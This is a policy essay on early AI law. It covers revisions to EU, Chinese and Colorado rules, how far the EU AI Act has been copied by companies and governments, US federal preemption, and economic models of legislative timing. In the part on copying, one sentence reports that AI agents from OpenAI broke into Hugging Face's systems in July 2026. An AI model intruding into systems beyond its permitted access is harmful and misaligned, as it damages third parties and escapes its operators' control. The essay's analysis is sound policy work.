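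None of these governments withdrew a rule because the harm behind it had proved imaginary, although critics of early law expect legislators to guard against the wrong danger. The EU and China had left something out of their rules, while Colorado had chosen an expensive way to prevent a harm that its legislators still take seriously. The compute threshold may prove an exception if computation turns out to have little to do with danger.

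The repairs were also quicker than most repairs to gene technology rules, where the EU took five years to change its definition for edited plants. But the comparison favours AI law, because almost all the changes came before the duties applied. The exception is the literacy duty, which legislators softened after it took effect in February 2025. Loosening a duty is the easiest kind of change, however, since companies that already met the stricter version lose little. The high-risk rules will be harder to change after 2027, when testing bodies will earn fees from assessments and companies will have paid for systems designed to pass them.

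## Have early AI laws been copied?

A flawed rule in the EU's AI Act does more harm if companies or governments elsewhere have adopted it. So far, large companies abroad have cited the Act more readily than governments have copied it. South Korea and Vietnam borrowed its idea of sorting AI by risk, while Japan and India chose lighter rules. The closest copying has been between two American states.

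### What companies disclose

The best evidence on companies comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company, which studies corporate use of AI with UNESCO. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports results for 2,973 companies. The percentages are large individually, but multiplying them together gives a small share.

| Group | Share of the group above | Companies |
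|---|---|---|
| All companies in the study | | 2,973 |
| Have a formal AI governance framework | 13% | About 386 |
| Cite the EU AI Act | 53% | About 205 |
| Are based outside the EU | 47% | About 96 |

The widely quoted finding that nearly half of the companies citing the Act are outside the EU therefore rests on about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. About 34 of them are American. Companies still cite the Act clearly more often than its rivals. Only 12% of companies with a framework cite the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency, and 10% cite international ISO standards.

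Every later number depends on the first percentage, but the AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), the foundation's full report, gives it as 13% in one place and 28.7% in another. The lower figure fits the rest of the data. The share was 34% in communications and 27% in information technology, but below 15% in most other sectors, so the average could not be almost 29%.

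More than three quarters of the companies in the sample are based outside the EU, so many of those citing the Act are likely to be foreign. Citation rates by region are therefore a fairer measure of interest in it. At least 16% of the EU companies cite the Act, compared with about 6% of North American companies and 2% of Asian ones. Information technology companies account for nearly 40% of the foreign citations.

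#### What a citation shows

The researchers told a language model to read annual reports, policies and websites and record only explicit statements. People then checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct their entries. A citation therefore shows that a company has publicly named the Act as a standard it follows. The study misses companies that follow the Act without mentioning it. It also favours large companies, which have more staff for such work, so the 3% probably overstates how many companies of all sizes cite the Act from abroad.

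Hajdari's claim that the foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act goes too far. The Act covers foreign providers that sell AI systems in the EU, and some whose systems produce results that people use there. An American company may cite the Act because it has to obey it. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates this kind of reach from the voluntary adoption that Bradford described, but Hajdari's study cannot show which one explains a citation.

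A citation also doesn't show that a company changed how it works. Foreign companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on basics such as having an AI plan and board oversight, but they may already have been careful, since a careless company has little reason to cite a foreign law. Practical controls are rarer. Across the whole sample, 12.4% of companies report a policy requiring human oversight of AI, and 2.7% report keeping a register of their AI models. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights. The Act's high-risk duties had not begun when the researchers collected the data, so these companies were not breaking it.

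An opinion writer in The Brussels Times cited the study in reply to people who had dismissed the Brussels Effect, but conceded that "influence is not the same as impact".

The EU AI Act affects some companies outside the EU through their customers. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examines how this could happen in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. Suppose a firm in Lagos calculates credit scores for a European bank. The Act may cover the firm directly because the bank uses its scores in the EU. Even if that is unclear, the bank may write audit rights, incident reports and evidence of testing into the contract. Neither the Act nor such contract terms would apply to a fraud detector that a Nigerian bank uses only in Nigeria. The GDPR reached Indian payroll firms through their customers in a similar way. The paper relies on documents and invented business cases,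 so it shows how the Act would reach African firms but doesn't measure how many are affected.

### Who signed the code of practice

Developers of general-purpose models can choose to follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to meet their duties under the Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

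Euronews reported in August 2025 that about 26 companies had initially signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation, and no major Chinese developer was on the list.

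Companies that sign the code signal that they intend to follow it. In return, the European Commission promised them simpler compliance and said it would focus on checking that they follow the code. The arrangement concerns duties under EU law, so a company can sign without promising anything to users in Brazil or Texas.

OpenAI offers the clearest evidence on whether signatories apply the code worldwide. In May 2026 it published one document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit both California's law and the EU's code (OpenAI, 2026). The foundation is still its company-wide Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first published in 2023, before either set of rules existed. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the new document makes OpenAI's Irish company responsible for the EU duties and an American company responsible for California's. The underlying safety work,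 however, seems to be largely shared.

That makes sense for the safety chapter. A developer normally tests a model for dangerous abilities once, before releasing it anywhere, so it would save little by skipping the tests for customers outside Europe. Copyright policies and paperwork are easier to limit to one market.

But shared practice does not show that the EU caused it. The Berlin think tank interface points out that the code's central requirement mirrors safety policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written. The code calls for more precision, for example by requiring developers to define unacceptable levels of risk in advance. On safety, the EU mostly turned the companies' existing practices into a legal expectation. This may have raised the standard for signatories that had no such policy, and it makes it harder for those that did to back out. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible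 AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, presents the company's recent changes to safety and transparency as in line with the EU framework. That is some evidence of an effect, though OpenAI has an interest in looking cooperative.

The Commission can now ask for more than public statements. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. By November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and how they had changed their practices in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three research and campaign groups argued that the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the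 EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

### Which governments borrowed what

Governments outside the EU have been choosier than companies. The table sets out seven cases.

| Country | Borrowed from the EU or shared with it | Refused or left out | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Attention to risk; transparency duties | Inspection before sale, outright bans, very large fines | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
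| Vietnam | Tiers of risk; extra duties for high-risk systems | The EU's separate tier of banned systems | Passed in December 2025, in force since March 2026 |
| Japan | General aims such as transparency | Binding duties with fines | Passed in May 2025, fully in force since September 2025 |
| Brazil | Tiers of risk | Some high-risk provisions, after industry objected | Senate approval in December 2024, then sent to the lower house |
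| Canada | Duties for "high-impact" systems | | Bill died in January 2025 |
| United Kingdom | | A single AI law | Existing regulators apply their own rules |
| India | Labels on AI-generated content | A separate AI law | Guidelines in November 2025, labelling rules in February 2026 |

**South Korea** has the law that people most often call a copy of the EU's AI Act, but it leaves out what makes the Act demanding. Anda Bologa, a researcher writing for CEPA, compared the two. A Korean developer of a "high-impact" system files a risk review with the ministry and may seek outside certification. Officials do most of their checking after the system is on the market. The largest fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), which a large company could treat as a minor expense. The EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

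Vietnam came closer to the EU's structure. Its National Assembly passed a general AI law that sorts systems into high, medium and low risk and puts the heaviest duties on the high-risk group. The law forbids certain acts but has no separate category of forbidden systems.

Japan's AI law is meant to promote the technology. Companies must cooperate with the government's policy, and officials can investigate abuses and give advice, but the law has no fines. In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025), the Madrid law professor Marco Almada grouped Japan's bill with South Korea's law as focused on innovation and doubted the common description of both as products of EU influence.

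**Brazil** borrowed the EU's risk tiers but tried to protect people's rights more strongly. Senators approved the bill after long debate, but industry had already persuaded them to weaken some of its provisions on high-risk systems. **Canada** was once the other main candidate to follow the EU. Its government proposed an AI law in 2022, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Canada has since turned to international cooperation and proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, which the open letter to EU leaders supports.

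The United Kingdom leaves AI to existing regulators in fields such as medicine and finance. The government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models, then delayed its bill. Indian officials concluded that existing laws could handle most AI risks for now. They later required labels on AI-generated images, audio and video. China and the EU had already adopted this requirement, so the rule alone does not show whose example India followed.

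#### Why there are few copies

Bologa found that the EU's AI Act was "inspiring few others". She counted only Canada and Brazil, which were drafting similar frameworks, and Peru, which has two AI laws that echo the EU's but weak means of enforcing them. Norway is adopting the Act, encouraged by its close economic ties to the EU. Switzerland has similar ties but rejected the Act's approach in favour of small changes to existing laws.

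She offers three explanations. The Act is complicated because it combines product inspections, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute. It came before international bodies had finished their own work on AI. And companies must pay for assessments before they earn anything, at a time when many governments see more benefit than danger in AI.

In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), the former Hong Kong legislator Charles Mok adds that governments want AI models trained in their own languages and AI companies of their own. A government building a national industry has less reason to accept a rule designed elsewhere. The GDPR, by contrast, spread when most countries were customers of American platforms and few hoped to build rivals. French and German critics also call the EU's AI Act too burdensome for small companies.

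Defenders of the Act can reply that the count came too soon, before most of the Act's duties had begun. The spread of data protection law supports patience, because countries passed their first such laws over a span of half a century. But governments that copied European privacy law could see how it had worked over years of practice. The AI Act's high-risk rules will not have that kind of record before 2028, so a cautious government may prefer to wait.

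Another reply is that a law can have influence without being copied in full. Governments are taking pieces of the Act, as Crum expected, and by that standard South Korea and Vietnam both show its influence. But risk tiers are also the easiest piece to invent independently. Almada notes that regulators everywhere share a set of ideas about managing risk, and that the Act itself took its definition of an AI system from the OECD.

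Bologa also suggested that a frightening failure could lead politicians to look for a ready-made law. An incident in July 2026 partly tested this theory, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The EU responded by renewing its push for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Officials in Brussels hoped that President Trump's losses in the November elections would make an agreement more likely. They were asking other governments to negotiate a new agreement, a more modest aim than having them adopt the Act.

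### Copying inside the United States

New York is the clearest case of one legislature following another. Its lawmakers rewrote the RAISE Act to match California's earlier SB 53, taking most of the text from it, but they kept some differences. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. A company that wants one procedure for both states will probably adopt New York's deadline, as Bradford's account of strict rules would predict.

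The sources of California's SB 53 are harder to trace. Before it passed, Governor Newsom appointed an expert panel. According to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the panel's report endorsed the AI Act's protection for whistleblowers and its exemption of open models from the heavier transparency duties unless they carry systemic risk. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but the vetoed SB 1047 did too, so California legislators had already proposed the idea before the panel endorsed the European version.

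California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The same figure appeared in SB 1047 and in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on such models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators kept its threshold, so an early federal rule has influenced state law after its repeal. If new training methods make the threshold outdated, the federal government can no longer correct it for California.

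Colorado's 2024 AI law was the American statute closest to the EU's approach, and American lawyers described it as influenced by the EU AI Act, but legislators replaced it before it took effect.

#### Federal attempts to override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Opponents of state AI rules proposed a federal moratorium on them, but the Senate rejected it in July 2025. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the task force has to win lawsuits. The department's decision to join xAI's case against Colorado showed that such pressure can have an effect even before a judge rules.

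Anthropic has also drafted federal legislation, a confidential bill that it circulated in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

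Amodei's proposals the following month went further on testing, but none of these ideas is law. Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November and will control the next Congress, but any new law would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

A federal override could both spread the states' model and freeze it. If Congress applied California's disclosure duties nationwide and barred states from adding to them, every leading American developer would follow a rule that began in California. But the rule could then be slow to change. New York rewrote its law in about three months, while Congress took ten years to reopen the 1986 hacking law and made it worse. Supporters of an override argue that developers should not have to satisfy fifty different laws. That argument is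 weaker for now because New York has mostly aligned its law with California's, but it would become stronger if other states wrote incompatible rules.

A federal law could set a minimum that states may exceed. Companies would then have one basic set of duties, and states could still try corrections that Congress might later copy.

### Exporting a weaker approach to rights

In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) expected parts of the AI Act to spread and argued that this could weaken the protection of rights around the world. They note that the EU can pass laws only in areas its member states have assigned to it, and protecting fundamental rights is not, by itself, one of them. The Commission therefore based most of the Act on its power to regulate the single market and used product safety regulation, a method it knew well from toys and machinery.

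Product safety officials estimate risk by combining a harm's likelihood with its severity. Almada and Radu think this works badly for rights, because some harms are hard to measure and others build up from many small ones. If a screening program reduces a woman's chance of an interview from 10% to 9%, an assessor who looks at one application may rate the harm as minor. But if most employers use the program, women as a group get a tenth fewer interviews.

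Critics also object to who decides what the Act requires in practice. Its requirements are general, so developers have to translate a duty such as avoiding discrimination into software. Most are then allowed to check their own compliance. Those who want more certainty turn to technical standards written by private committees. An arbitrary reading of the law can become part of a large system and then be slow to change.

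The weakness could spread in two ways. Companies and customers abroad might assume that a system meeting EU standards respects people's rights, and stop looking for harms the standards leave out. Governments with few experts might copy the Act's structure to save effort, although most face no such limit on their powers and could give people direct rights instead.

Almada and Radu thought the EU was also weakening the best alternative to the Act, a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy that the Council of Europe was negotiating. The treaty was based on principles that would apply to all AI systems, but the EU's governments instructed the Commission to push for a text fully compatible with the Act. If the treaty followed the Act's approach too closely, other countries would lose a model designed around rights, and the EU would lose a way to make up for the gaps in its own law.

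The company study offers some support. About 18% of companies say they assess AI's effects on data protection, but only 7% say they assess its effects on human rights, which are harder to reduce to a checklist. But those figures cover the whole sample, and companies may have neglected human rights just as much before the Act.

Governments have mostly changed the EU's AI Act when borrowing from it. Brazil's bill added rights for individuals to the EU's risk tiers, so a legislature can copy the Act's structure while fixing its weakness on individual rights. South Korea left out the product inspections. The final Act also requires some users of high-risk systems, such as public bodies, to assess the effect on fundamental rights. That duty starts in December 2027, and the Commission was still asking for comments on a draft form for the assessment in November 2026, so a government that copied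 the Act early got the duty without any official guidance on how to carry it out.

The harm also depends on what other countries would have done on their own. If Vietnam would otherwise have passed no AI law, an imperfect one may protect its people better than nothing. Almada and Radu's warning matters most for countries that were ready to write stronger protections but settled for the European version, and nobody has yet identified such a country.

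### Has the Act met the conditions for a Brussels Effect?

Bradford's five conditions explain much of this mixed record.

| Condition | Evidence that the Act meets it | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | OpenAI's chief executive suggested in May 2023 that the company might leave Europe, and dropped the idea within a week | Many governments want home-grown models |
| Regulatory capacity | Large fines, and power to demand access to models since August 2026 | Few staff to evaluate models; late technical standards |
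| Strict rules | Bans, and duties for the most powerful models | High-risk duties postponed; China has detailed rules on recommendations and labels |
| Targets that cannot move away | The Act can reach foreign systems whose results people use in the EU | A provider may judge that its own system does not pose a high risk |
| Separate versions cost too much | Training a second general-purpose model would be very expensive | A company can sell a banned product elsewhere or build EU-only features |

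Of these conditions, expectations have changed most about regulatory capacity. In 2024 Almada and Radu thought the EU had enough, because it had hired experts and could draw on decades of experience regulating products. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers began. That may be enough to read documents from a few leading developers, but it is a small team for testing whether the developers' claims are true. A company has less reason to apply a rule worldwide if it doubts that anybody will check it in Europe.

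The Act meets the conditions best for general-purpose models, where a few companies sell the same product everywhere. It meets them least well for bans and for systems that governments buy. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted much of this in 2022, as did Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, which forecast that effects would vary widely between sectors and that Europe alone would not set a comprehensive world standard. Both forecasts came before the postponement. Duties have yet to begin for most of the hiring and medical systems that Siegmann and Anderljung thought likely to spread EU rules abroad.

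### What data would settle the matter

To see whether companies follow EU rules elsewhere, researchers need to compare what they sell inside and outside the EU. Hiring software will be a good test after December 2027, when EU rules will require it to keep records and let a person override it. Researchers could buy the same program in Germany and Texas and check whether the American version has those functions. If sellers include them everywhere, and added them only as the deadline approached, that would be strong evidence of a de facto Brussels Effect.

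The foundation could also repeat its study, separating companies that the Act covers from those it does not. More citations among companies with large European sales would mostly show that the law applies to them. If those companies increasingly adopted practices such as model registers and human oversight for products they sell only at home, that would show the Act's rules spreading beyond its legal reach.

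Meta is a useful comparison for the EU's code because it faces the same law as the signatories but refused to sign. Researchers could record when each developer began publishing its risk thresholds, test results and incident reports, and compare those dates with the code's publication in July 2025. Developers' answers to the AI Office's information requests would show more than their public statements do, if the Commission publishes at least a summary.

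Greenleaf's method of checking privacy laws against ten distinctive European features would also work for governments' AI laws. The list should include choices peculiar to the EU, such as its eight high-risk areas or the particular uses it bans, and leave out anything legislators could have taken from the OECD, such as the definition of an AI system or a general commitment to transparency. Drafting records and interviews would then show whether officials in Hanoi or Seoul consulted the EU's text, and which parts they considered and rejected.

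## What is lost by waiting?

Britain's government has delayed its AI bill, so it can still see how the EU's high-risk duties work before it legislates. But a government that waits may lose the chance to act. An international group of experts, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, calls this trade-off an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave a society unprepared or make the harm impossible to contain.

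### The worth of keeping a choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open. A family that hears a railway may run past its house does better to postpone an expensive extension until the route is public, even if the extension looks worthwhile today. Waiting is worth more when the family can't recover the money and useful news is coming, and less when it badly needs the room now.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through an example in which a government can end a form of pollution for an unrecoverable $2 billion. The policy would prevent an estimated $2.5 billion of damage, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison favours acting now. But in ten years the government will learn whether each tonne does 50% less harm than it now thinks or 50% more, with equal probability. If the harm turns out to be lower, the policy will not be worth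 its cost.

Waiting saves an expected $1.33 billion, because the government has only an even chance of ever paying and would pay ten years later. But it also causes an expected $1.24 billion in extra damage, so waiting is better by about $87 million, even though the policy looked like a bargain.

Small changes reverse the answer. If the pollution breaks down half as fast, the extra damage rises to $1.49 billion, and acting now is better by $162 million. Being able to partly reverse the policy also favours acting now, which becomes the better choice on the original numbers once the government could recover about three quarters of the cost after ten years. Greater uncertainty favours waiting. If each tonne might prove harmless or twice as harmful as expected, waiting is better by about half a billion dollars, because it may spare the government from paying to stop a harmless pollutant.

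Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, treat a law as an investment of this kind. Legislators cannot recover what they spend on making a law that fails, they are unsure of its benefits, and they can usually put it off. If they wait, they lose whatever good the law would have done in the meantime. Parisi, Fon and Ghei also consider laws that legislators learn from as soon as they take effect, which is a reason to pass them sooner.

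In draft guidance for American regulators, quoted in the CGO's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, officials suggested real options analysis mainly for cases in which irreversibility or timing matters a great deal. They warned that delay may be especially costly when a rule protects against irreversible harm.

### Models of a risky new technology

Economists have built similar models for AI. In most of them, waiting means delaying the technology rather than the law. A government needs a rule to slow a technology, so models in which caution about AI is the best choice often support legislating early.

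In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy where each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case the damage grows with its power and some industries cannot switch back. People learn about the danger only as time passes, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In a numerical example, people initially see a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average. After 20 years without a disaster, their estimate falls to about 8%.

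The best plan is to spread the technology slowly, beginning with the industries where it could do the least damage. In the example, this takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%. Faster improvement lengthens the plan because a more powerful technology would do more damage in a disaster, and because starting late loses little when most of the gains lie far in the future.

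Companies left to themselves would move too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve matters by barring the most dangerous uses until the risk looks low enough, which they see as support for the EU's method of sorting AI by use. They stress that nobody knows the true values of the numbers in their model, so the 40-year figure is not a forecast.

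Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption and often reaches the opposite advice. In his model, people discover harm only by using the technology, and they are more likely to notice it the more they use it. Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it would do 3 of harm per period. On average it loses 0.2 per period, so a cautious government would not adopt it.

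But suppose the government can withdraw the system later. Full use in the first period loses 0.2 on average but shows whether the system is safe. There is a 60% chance that it is safe and gains 1 in the second period, so the whole trial gains 0.4 on average. If nobody can withdraw the system, full use loses 0.4 on average over the two periods, and smaller trials also lose on average. The system is therefore worth trying only if the government can withdraw it.

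Gans calls learning about a product without real-world use "lab learning". It suits products that work the same way in the laboratory as outside, such as drugs. It works less well for a social media algorithm, whose effects depend on how millions of people change their behaviour. For such products, an early law that restricts use would also deprive legislators of evidence.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, add disagreement about the risk by assuming that developers are more optimistic than the public. Making developers pay for the harm they cause is then not enough, because optimistic developers do not expect to pay. They recommend that a regulator either allow a release or require a trial with a limited number of users, and then use the results to approve or withdraw the system. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model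 in April 2026 as an example of such a trial. If a release cannot be reversed, the regulator has to decide at the start and should allow only systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have changed their advice. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they found that neither official approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and favoured combining tests with liability. A legislature that had put that advice into law would already have had a reason to reconsider the law.

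*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people learn about both by using it and by letting time pass. It assumes that nobody can scale the technology back down and that the regulator doesn't know what the developer knows. The rule with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how far the developer may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. Restraint now preserves the option of stopping later. The paper also shows that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon such a cap halfway. This gives some theoretical support to the speed limit that Amodei wants, although his would apply to AI systems that improve themselves.

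In all these models, the regulator can adopt the right rule on the first day and change it when the evidence changes, without a vote, a lawsuit or a lobbying campaign. Real governments lack that freedom, and the dispute over early AI law is largely about whether they can get a rule right early or change it later.

### An illustration over two periods

The following example adds that difficulty back, using invented numbers. A law that fits the real danger is worth +10 in each of two periods, an ill-fitting law is worth −10, and having no law is worth 0.

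A government that legislates in the first period has an even chance of getting the law right, so its expected gain is zero. In the second period, a fitting law gains 10. An ill-fitting law also gains 10 if legislators repair it, which happens with probability *r*, and otherwise loses another 10. The expected value of the second period is therefore 5 + ½ × (10*r* − 10(1 − *r*)) = 10*r*.

A government that waits gets nothing in the first period. By the second, it knows what the danger is and passes a fitting law with probability *q*, or otherwise passes no law. Waiting is therefore worth 10*q*.

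The early law is better if the chance of repairing a bad law, *r*, is larger than the chance of passing a good one late, *q*. How much a government learns by waiting does not settle the matter, because that knowledge helps only if the legislature can act on it.

The table's base case favours waiting, with a 40% chance of repair and a 60% chance of late passage. Each row changes one assumption.

| Change to the example | Early law | Waiting | Better choice |
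|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | Waiting |
| In the first period there is a 5% chance of a permanent loss of 100, which only a fitting law prevents | 1.5 | 1 | Early law |
| An ill-fitting early law does damage of 4 that repair cannot undo | 2 | 6 | Waiting |
| The early law has a 70% chance of fitting | 10.4 | 6 | Early law |
| The early law has a 30% chance of fitting | −2.4 | 6 | Waiting |
| A late law also has a one-in-four chance of not fitting | 4 | 3 | Early law |
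| A second country copies the early law, but would otherwise have waited with the same 60% chance | 8 | 12 | Waiting |
| A second country copies the early law, and would otherwise never have legislated | 8 | 6 | Early law |

Irreversible harm is a reason to legislate early, because neither repairs nor a later law can undo it. But an early law can also do lasting damage. The American limit on encryption left weak keys in web servers for fifteen years after officials dropped it.

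When a second country copies the first country's law, it spreads the law's results, good or bad. Whether that helps depends on what the second country would have done alone. The last two rows assume that both countries are equally good at repairing flawed rules, but a copier may be better at it. Several countries that had copied Europe's approach to engineered crops exempted gene-edited plants years before the EU did.

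The result depends most on the chance that the early law fits. Critics put that chance well below half and supporters put it higher, so many of their disagreements about timing come from different views of how well legislators understand the danger. A modest law, such as a duty to report incidents, is more likely to fit because it rests on fewer assumptions, but it also prevents less.

Legislators have more control over *r* than over *q*. They can make repair more likely when they write the law, for example by letting an agency change the details, though past repairs took anywhere from a few months to more than two decades. The chance of passing a law later depends on elections, scandals and opponents. It may even fall as people learn more, because companies that discover a rule would cost them money have a new reason to block it.

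### Do chances to legislate close?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that the periods when lawmakers are ready to act, which it calls "policy windows", can close. Its main example is the security of the internet.

The US Defense Department built the early internet for a small group of users who trusted one another. Researchers were already warning about computer crime in the 1970s. A 1976 article documented 339 cases, with an average loss of $544,000, and proposed ways to make systems safer. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. He only wanted to count the machines on the internet, but he could not stop the program, and within a day it had compromised 5% to 10% of them.

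Morris became the first person convicted under the 1986 hacking law. Officials dealt with the incident but left the network's design and its weaknesses in place. By 2002 control of the internet had passed from one government department to many users, service providers and companies, none of which could rebuild it alone. The panel concludes that the flaws had "effectively become locked in".

This is good evidence that a technology becomes harder to change as more people depend on it, which is Collingridge's point. It is weaker evidence about laws. The lock-in was technical, because the cost of changing the network kept the flaws in place and no statute required them. The panel does not describe a security law that could have passed in 1988 but not later.

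It is also unclear whether such a law would have helped. Four years after the worm, American officials were limiting the strength of exported encryption, so a security law from the same government might have made things worse. The panel's cost estimates are hard to reconcile. It puts the damage at millions of dollars a year, but consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. It concedes that AI differs from the internet, because developers can test a model in isolation and have more control over its release.

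The panel's tobacco example is closer to a legal window. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. In 1966 the first federal rule required a single line on each packet, warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Cigarette companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and opposed a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. Weak federal rules then overrode stronger state efforts. The companies did not settle with the states until 1998, at a cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

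Here the weak law that legislators passed, rather than delay, stood in the way of a better one, so acting early can also use up the chance to legislate well. Percy and colleagues mention a similar argument about nuclear power, that weak early rules created a false sense of security until accidents turned the public against the industry.

#### Laws that came after a shock

Other cases suggest that opportunities to legislate return. The EU and China both added rules after ChatGPT appeared, and the EU banned tools for making sexual deepfakes only after people had used them widely.

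After a shock, legislators know which harm to address, so a law passed then has a better chance of fitting the problem. But the law comes too late for the first victims, which matters most when the harm is so large that nobody could recover from it. Waiting for a shock also helps only if the harm is visible enough to cause one. Biased hiring software may never do so, because each rejected applicant sees only one decision.

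Elections can also reopen the chance to legislate. Until November 2026, the Republican-led Congress mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Democrats now plan many bills on AI and data centres for January 2027, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes their aims a month after the vote. Franzen (2026), in *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, notes that control of Congress also lets them challenge the Trump administration without a new AI law, through investigations and spending negotiations.

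The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Voters had also passed more than 30 local and state measures restricting data centres, but he thought AI had not decided people's votes outside those measures and some local races. The chance to legislate in Washington returned largely for other reasons, so a legislator who had chosen in 2024 to wait could not have counted on it.

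It has not fully reopened. Hashim expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Overriding a veto by President Trump takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives would have to join them. A bill that Trump would sign is likely to be milder than the one most Democrats want. In a Cato Institute commentary, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) welcomes this as a chance for light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation.

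Supporters of strict rules then have to choose again between acting early and waiting. They could accept a mild federal law in 2027 and try to strengthen it, or hold out until a new president takes office in January 2029. The mild law would be a useful start if it let states pass stricter ones. If it overrode state laws, as the first federal tobacco rules did, California and New York could no longer fix their own.
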